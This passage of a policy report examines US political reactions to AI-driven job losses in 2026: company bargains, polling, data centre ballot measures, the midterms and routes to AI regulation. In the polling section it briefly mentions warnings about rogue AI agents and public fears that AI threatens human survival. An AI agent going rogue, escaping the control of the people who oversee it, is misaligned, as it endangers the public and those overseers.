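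Promises may also be easier to enforce with AI than with a trade deal, which needs votes only once. AI companies will need permits for data centres and power lines for many years, and voters and local governments could withhold them if the companies broke their promises. However, a company with data centres in many places might not need any one community's approval.

### Whether AI companies can write the bargain

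The political scientist Andrew Hall accepts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals are serious but doubts that the companies are the right ones to make them. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems, he gives three reasons why the plans will not become a lasting settlement.

Hall argues that Americans won their major social programmes through political conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikers and rival populist movements were demanding more. Hall also argues that the companies lack legitimacy, because they would cause the disruption and want to keep their position after it, and compares their plans to a settlement offer made before the negotiation has begun. Hall expects the public to demand more than any of the companies has offered. If many people lost their jobs, voters might want bans on AI in some industries,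 a right for workers to veto automation and much higher taxes.

The Jobs Bank illustrates Hall's historical point well, since a strike made it far more generous than General Motors had first offered. But those terms did not make the deal last. Looser rules later helped make the programme hard to defend, so a bargain that workers win through conflict can still lose public support.

Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* makes the complaint about legitimacy more harshly. It calls OpenAI's paper marketing in the form of policy, and points to a section on helping workers start companies with AI that states no role for the government.

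Both companies have partly answered these criticisms. OpenAI says people should choose among its ideas "through the democratic process", and it received more than 400 responses. Anthropic calls its October 2025 list a starting point for debate, and says taxes on tokens or computing power deserve serious study even though they would reduce its own revenue. These are reasonable replies to the charge that the companies want to dictate terms, but the conflict of interest remains, because a company can sincerely support one tax while hoping to head off a heavier one.

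AI companies are no longer the only ones making proposals. When Hall wrote in May 2026, no state or federal bill dealt with displacement on the scale that AI executives had predicted. By the end of October, the four bills in the table did. Sanders's bill also supports Hall's prediction that demands would escalate. About ten weeks after OpenAI suggested that AI companies help to start a public fund, Sanders proposed taking half their stock, before any mass layoffs had happened.

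Hall thinks the companies should concentrate on measurement instead. Their data on which tasks customers hand over to AI could help governments and workers anticipate job losses and bargain with better information. Hall also suggests that the companies commit now to share profits and compensate workers if measured unemployment reaches an agreed level. This would avoid paying for a crisis that might never come, but someone would still have to decide how much of the unemployment AI had caused. If the companies supplied the data, people who had lost their jobs might not trust the answer.

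## Job fears, AI regulation and political stability in the United States

The four bills in Congress need the support of voters, most of whom still have jobs. During 2026 these voters grew more worried about AI and the jobs it might take, but there is little sign that they turned against people who had lost work to it. This is only weak evidence of solidarity, because there has been hardly anyone to resent so far. Few people have lost a job to AI, and no special programme pays those who have.

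The anger also matters for laws unrelated to aid. Governments are deciding whether to require companies to test their most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anger over jobs could help pass these safety rules, lead to other demands instead, or weaken the institutions that would enforce the rules.

### Job fears in the polls

In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025, and only 7% expected an increase. According to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*, far fewer, 30%, worried that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Gallup's figure is similar, at 27% of workers, up seven points from the year before (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs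 to Technology*).

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho notes a similar gap in a 2023 survey, in which 62% expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce but only 28% expected it to affect their own job. He suspects wishful thinking, but the two answers are compatible. If AI took one job in 20, the people who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of those who felt safe.

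Young adults are also growing warier of AI and worry that it will take jobs (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Their worry fits the evidence that employers have cut back most on hiring people in their early twenties. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys on AI in general and finds more negative than positive views in each. In one of them, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

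*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of over 7,300 adults, in which respondents expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. A recession usually hurts owners as well as workers, but with AI, many people expect somebody else to get the gains, which makes it easier to blame the companies.

### How highly voters ranked AI in November

Worry about AI did not at first make it a leading issue. In May, Hall reported in Free Systems that AI was not among the 20 issues Americans considered most important. In an April poll that let people answer in their own words, no more than 1% named it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who expects AI policy to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, conceded that it did not appear on Gallup's list.

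By the midterm elections of 3 November, much of the argument was about data centres, the warehouse-like complexes of servers that AI systems run on. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) goes further and calls them a top issue for a majority.

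These results are compatible, because a voter can put the economy first and still care about data centres. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology industry lobby group, pointed out that AI and data centres came last among the five issues in one exit poll, at 23%. The journalist Brian Merchant replied that nearly a quarter of voters is a lot. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) accepts that most voters were thinking more about prices, a war, corruption and Donald Trump.

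None of these figures separates fear of losing work to AI from other worries. A mother whose son cannot find a first job in insurance would probably count as an economy voter. The polls therefore show that AI had become politically important by November, but not how much of its importance came from fears about jobs.

### Whom Americans blame

*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* describes a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom they expect AI to help and harm. The researchers used latent class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers. A respondent who expects AI to leave shoppers worse off and replace skilled workers would tend to be placed in a different group from one who expects lower prices and better tools.

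*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that a significant share of the public saw AI as a threat, harmful to consumers and likely to replace workers' skills. People who held these beliefs were more likely to favor delaying job losses over helping workers adapt, and the beliefs divided people along existing party lines. This kind of survey cannot show that the beliefs cause the policy preferences, since people who already distrust large companies may give hostile answers to both sets of questions.

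The division in the survey is between supporters of different parties, not between displaced workers and people still in work. Other polls find the same party gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious.

Some politicians are trying to cross party lines on AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, were the main speakers at a Washington conference that demanded a stop to AI and its data centres. They warned about threats to jobs and human survival. Robert Reich, labour secretary under Bill Clinton, writes in *The rise of AI populism* (The Mining Journal, 2026) that both attacked the "corporate oligarchs" behind AI. He hopes that populist anger is moving away from immigrants and other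 scapegoats.

Two speakers at one conference do not amount to a coalition, and Reich has long wanted Democrats to take on large corporations. Sanders and Bannon also agree more on whom to blame than on what to do afterwards. When Magistro and colleagues asked about responses to job losses, Republicans preferred limits on immigration to every other option, including retraining. An alliance that agrees on stopping data centres could break up once it had to decide who should get a payment.

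*Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects victory speeches by Democrats who won in the November elections. In one, Sherrod Brown, the new senator from Ohio, said, "I do not work for data centers." Because Hendrix picked speeches that mentioned technology, they can show what these politicians said about it but not how much it mattered to them overall.

Some criticism of AI companies draws on their own market estimates. In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that Anthropic put its potential market at $40 trillion a year, a figure based largely on the earnings of knowledge workers worldwide. The article argues that the industry cannot repay its investors without replacing a large share of those workers. That may be too strong, since a company can also charge for tools that make workers more productive. But an office worker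 who reads the $40 trillion figure has an obvious reason to see the company, rather than a laid-off colleague, as the opponent.

### Where exposed workers live and how they vote

The office jobs most exposed to AI cluster in and around large cities. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* examines how people in these jobs vote. Fortune (2026) reports one of its main results: 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI lean Democratic, and those 62 hold 75% of the group's population. Brookings calls this "occupational sorting", meaning the pattern comes from where office jobs are, not from anything about AI that targets Democrats. Another Fortune article points out that Democrats also run many of these places, so they could lose the most if voters started blaming local politicians.

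This geography could divide workers. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, suggests in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans could dismiss the losses as a problem for other people in Democratic cities, and that some of their voters might even enjoy seeing well-paid professionals lose out. Hall quotes Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, saying that AI "disrupts humanities-trained, largely Democratic voters" and gives more economic power to working-class people with vocational training. Karp is already making this argument, but his remark isn't evidence that voters believe it.

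Leicht thinks Republicans could combine this with a promise of construction and factory jobs from AI infrastructure. The midterms made that harder. Most Republicans in the CBS News exit polls opposed a data centre in their own area, even though most of them still voted Republican. A party would struggle to win over manual workers by promising jobs from data centres that their neighbours oppose.

Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, estimate that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million most exposed workers are in occupations whose workers could generally cope well with changing jobs. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical work, would find it much harder. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University predicts in *Fortune* that exposed suburban professionals, many of them in swing states, will become an unusually forceful political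 movement because they "know their congressman's phone number". If he is right, the workers with the most influence would be those who need help least. They might demand protection for their own professions, while better unemployment benefits would do more for clerks.

All of this depends on exposed workers losing jobs or pay. Hall cites an argument by the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla that complex jobs combine many tasks and may therefore be harder to automate than simpler ones. If so, the first large losses could come in other jobs.

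### Hall's threshold and the view that the backlash has begun

Hall distinguishes anxiety about AI from a backlash, in which voters make concrete demands for punitive policies. In May 2026 Hall argued that a backlash would start if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and people had a clear story that AI was to blame. In a labour force of about 170 million, a two-point rise would put about 3.4 million more people out of work.

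Hall calls the figure arbitrary but gives a reason for its size. By recent estimates, each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A two-point rise before the 2028 election could reduce the Republican share by about two points, which would have been enough to make Trump lose in 2024. These estimates come from ordinary downturns, when the economy shrinks, so they may not apply if unemployment rises during a boom.

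Hall thinks the effect would extend beyond displaced workers. Political scientists have found that voters judge the national economy partly by what happens to people like themselves. A teacher with a secure job might turn against the government because friends have been laid off or a daughter cannot find work. The votes in places exposed to Chinese imports suggested that people who kept their jobs can account for much of a political shift.

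The unemployment rate is a doubtful trigger, however, because it leaves out people who stop looking for work. If the effect is proportional to that in the harshest scenario Dynan and colleagues examined, the loss of one job in 20 would raise the rate by only about 1.7 points, just under Hall's threshold. A slow fall in the hiring of young people might barely affect the rate but still anger many families.

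The opposing view is that the backlash has already started. By May, Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* was describing protests that delayed data centres, workers who threatened strikes and executives who were booed. In November, voters opposed data centres in all but one of 41 local ballot measures, many of which imposed bans or temporary halts. Merchant reads this as a rejection of data centres, AI and the billionaires behind them. The bans meet Hall's definition of a backlash because they are concrete and punitive, and they came without a two-point rise in unemployment.

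Hall argued in May that people opposed data centres more because they did not want a large building nearby than because of AI. Research by the Annenberg Public Policy Center supports this. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points to 61%, while the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country stayed at 39%. If anger at AI had been driving the opposition, both figures would probably have risen.

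At most, the evidence therefore shows that a backlash against AI data centers has begun. There has been little backlash so far over AI job losses, though Sanders's bill to take AI companies' stock may be an early sign of one.

### Three routes from job anger to AI policy

In each route, anger over jobs must change something that then affects how the country governs advanced AI. The evidence is better for the first link than for the second.

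| Route | First link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| A majority for AI regulation | Seeing AI do their work makes people want more regulation: observed in an experiment | Their support produces safety laws: conjecture |
| Data centre bans and job protection | Voters pass bans: observed, but job anger may not be the main cause | Bans push safety rules aside: conjecture |
| Loss of trust | People distrust AI companies: observed, but not clearly because of jobs | Distrust makes safety rules unenforceable: conjecture |

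#### A majority for regulation

Large majorities already favour regulation. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in late September, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. About 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

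Job fears may have contributed to support for AI regulation. In the experiment that Battiston and colleagues mention, workers who watched an AI do one of their main tasks became more supportive of regulating AI. But the September poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents, and 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Many of them would probably want safety standards even if their jobs were secure.

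Safety rules also do little for people who want to keep their jobs. The AI system that replaced the insurance worker could pass every safety test and still do her work. If a politician won her vote by attacking AI companies and then passed a law on safety testing, she would still be out of work and might feel cheated.

The 2026 elections do not show whether supporting safety rules wins votes. Two networks of political action committees, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. They probably lost because Republicans did badly overall. Franzen (2026),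 in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress.

The networks' largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for large AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, before job fears reached their present level, so a state can pass a safety law without anger over jobs.

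Party divisions remain the main obstacle to regulating AI. Hall found that people in both parties support regulation when asked in general terms, but that Democrats are much more willing than Republicans to intervene when the questions are specific. Similarly, in state labour bills, Democrats have mostly tried to limit how employers use AI to monitor, hire and fire people, while Republicans have preferred to collect data and plan training. The White House published a framework in March 2026 that focused on overriding state AI laws, and Trump can veto bills from the new Congress. Leicht warns supporters of regulation not to rely on anger about jobs, because Republicans have good reason to stop voters from concluding that lost jobs call for AI rules.

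#### Data centre bans and job protection

Opposition to data centres has affected both construction and election campaigns. The Week's *The data center backlash* reports that at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and that at least 67 towns had temporary bans. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that candidates in both parties distanced themselves from projects. Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had promised a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

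Much of this anger is about electricity bills rather than jobs. Brookings cites a 2026 survey in which 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise their electricity rates. Banning data centres is also a poor way to protect jobs. If a town refuses one, an insurer there can still rent computing power from another state and replace its claims staff.

There is no good evidence that bans have reduced interest in safety rules. While opposition to data centres rose in the Annenberg surveys, the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national halt to data centre construction until strong regulations are in place, so they treat data centres as a way to get rules. The conference with Bannon also addressed data centres, jobs and human survival together.

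Job fears are more likely to crowd out AI safety rules in legislatures, which can deal with only so many bills. The main provisions of the four job bills in Congress do not address how safely AI systems behave. If a wave of layoffs came, members of Congress might pass similar bills and feel they had dealt with AI. Hall and McGuire both warn that waiting for a crisis makes a hasty, badly designed response more likely.

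Job protection could still affect safety indirectly. Limits on replacing staff would reduce companies' income from AI, and construction bans would make computing power scarcer, so both might slow development. Companies might instead move development abroad, beyond the reach of American safety rules. Protest slowed the spread of nuclear power, according to Axios, but nobody has shown that opposition to data centres has slowed the development of the most capable AI systems.

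#### Loss of trust

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. This distrust could build support for safety rules, since people who distrust companies want someone to check on them. It would become a problem if people also distrusted the checkers, and dismissed reports that an AI system was safe or official counts of the jobs it had replaced.

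No study described here measures whether job losses from AI reduce trust in government. Trust was low long before ChatGPT, so low trust now is not evidence that AI caused it. Political spending by the industry could reduce trust further. AI-focused committees spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, which may convince people that companies are buying the rules they want.

AI money in politics seems to have achieved little so far, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that it was clearly not working. Angry voters mostly used local ballots and elected candidates from an established party. The evidence here gives no sign that AI job fears have destabilised the country on the indicators that matter most, such as whether people turn to violence or to parties that reject the system.

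A harder test would come if national rules overrode state AI laws, as both Leading the Future and the White House want. One set of national rules could be better than 50 different sets, but if the rules were weak, people who had just voted for tougher ones would have some reason to think that voting had not mattered. It is unclear whether they would then give up on politics or vote in greater numbers.

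### Economic concentration and democracy

Carvalho's concern is that AI could weaken democracy even if every system did what its owners wanted. The essay describes a process with four steps:

1. Governments want growth and fear foreign rivals, so they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules.
2. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics.
3. Because AI matters for national security, the largest companies become partners of the state.
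4. Firms and whole countries depend on their systems, so the companies gain political power by threatening to cut off access.

Carvalho's second mechanism is the loss of workers' bargaining power, which they have historically had because owners needed their labor. The strike that forced General Motors to expand the Jobs Bank succeeded because the company could not make cars without its workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, strikes would lose their force, and elites would have little reason to keep paying for public education or an income for displaced people.

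Carvalho presents this as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome. The four-step process also requires the leading companies to stay well ahead of competitors, since cheap rival systems would reduce their power. The loss of workers' bargaining power does not depend on that lead, so competition between AI companies alone would not prevent it.

The American economy is a long way from this scenario. In Anthropic's most extreme projection, as In These Times describes it, nearly one in five knowledge workers would be out of a job by 2030, and labour's share of national income would fall from 60% to 45%. Even after a loss that large, owners would still depend heavily on the people earning the remaining 45%.

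Events in 2026 offer mixed evidence on the first step. The White House has tried to free AI companies from state laws, as Carvalho's account would predict. But voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they were on the ballot. The public may therefore keep some bargaining power even if workers lose theirs, but only while the companies still need to build data centres.
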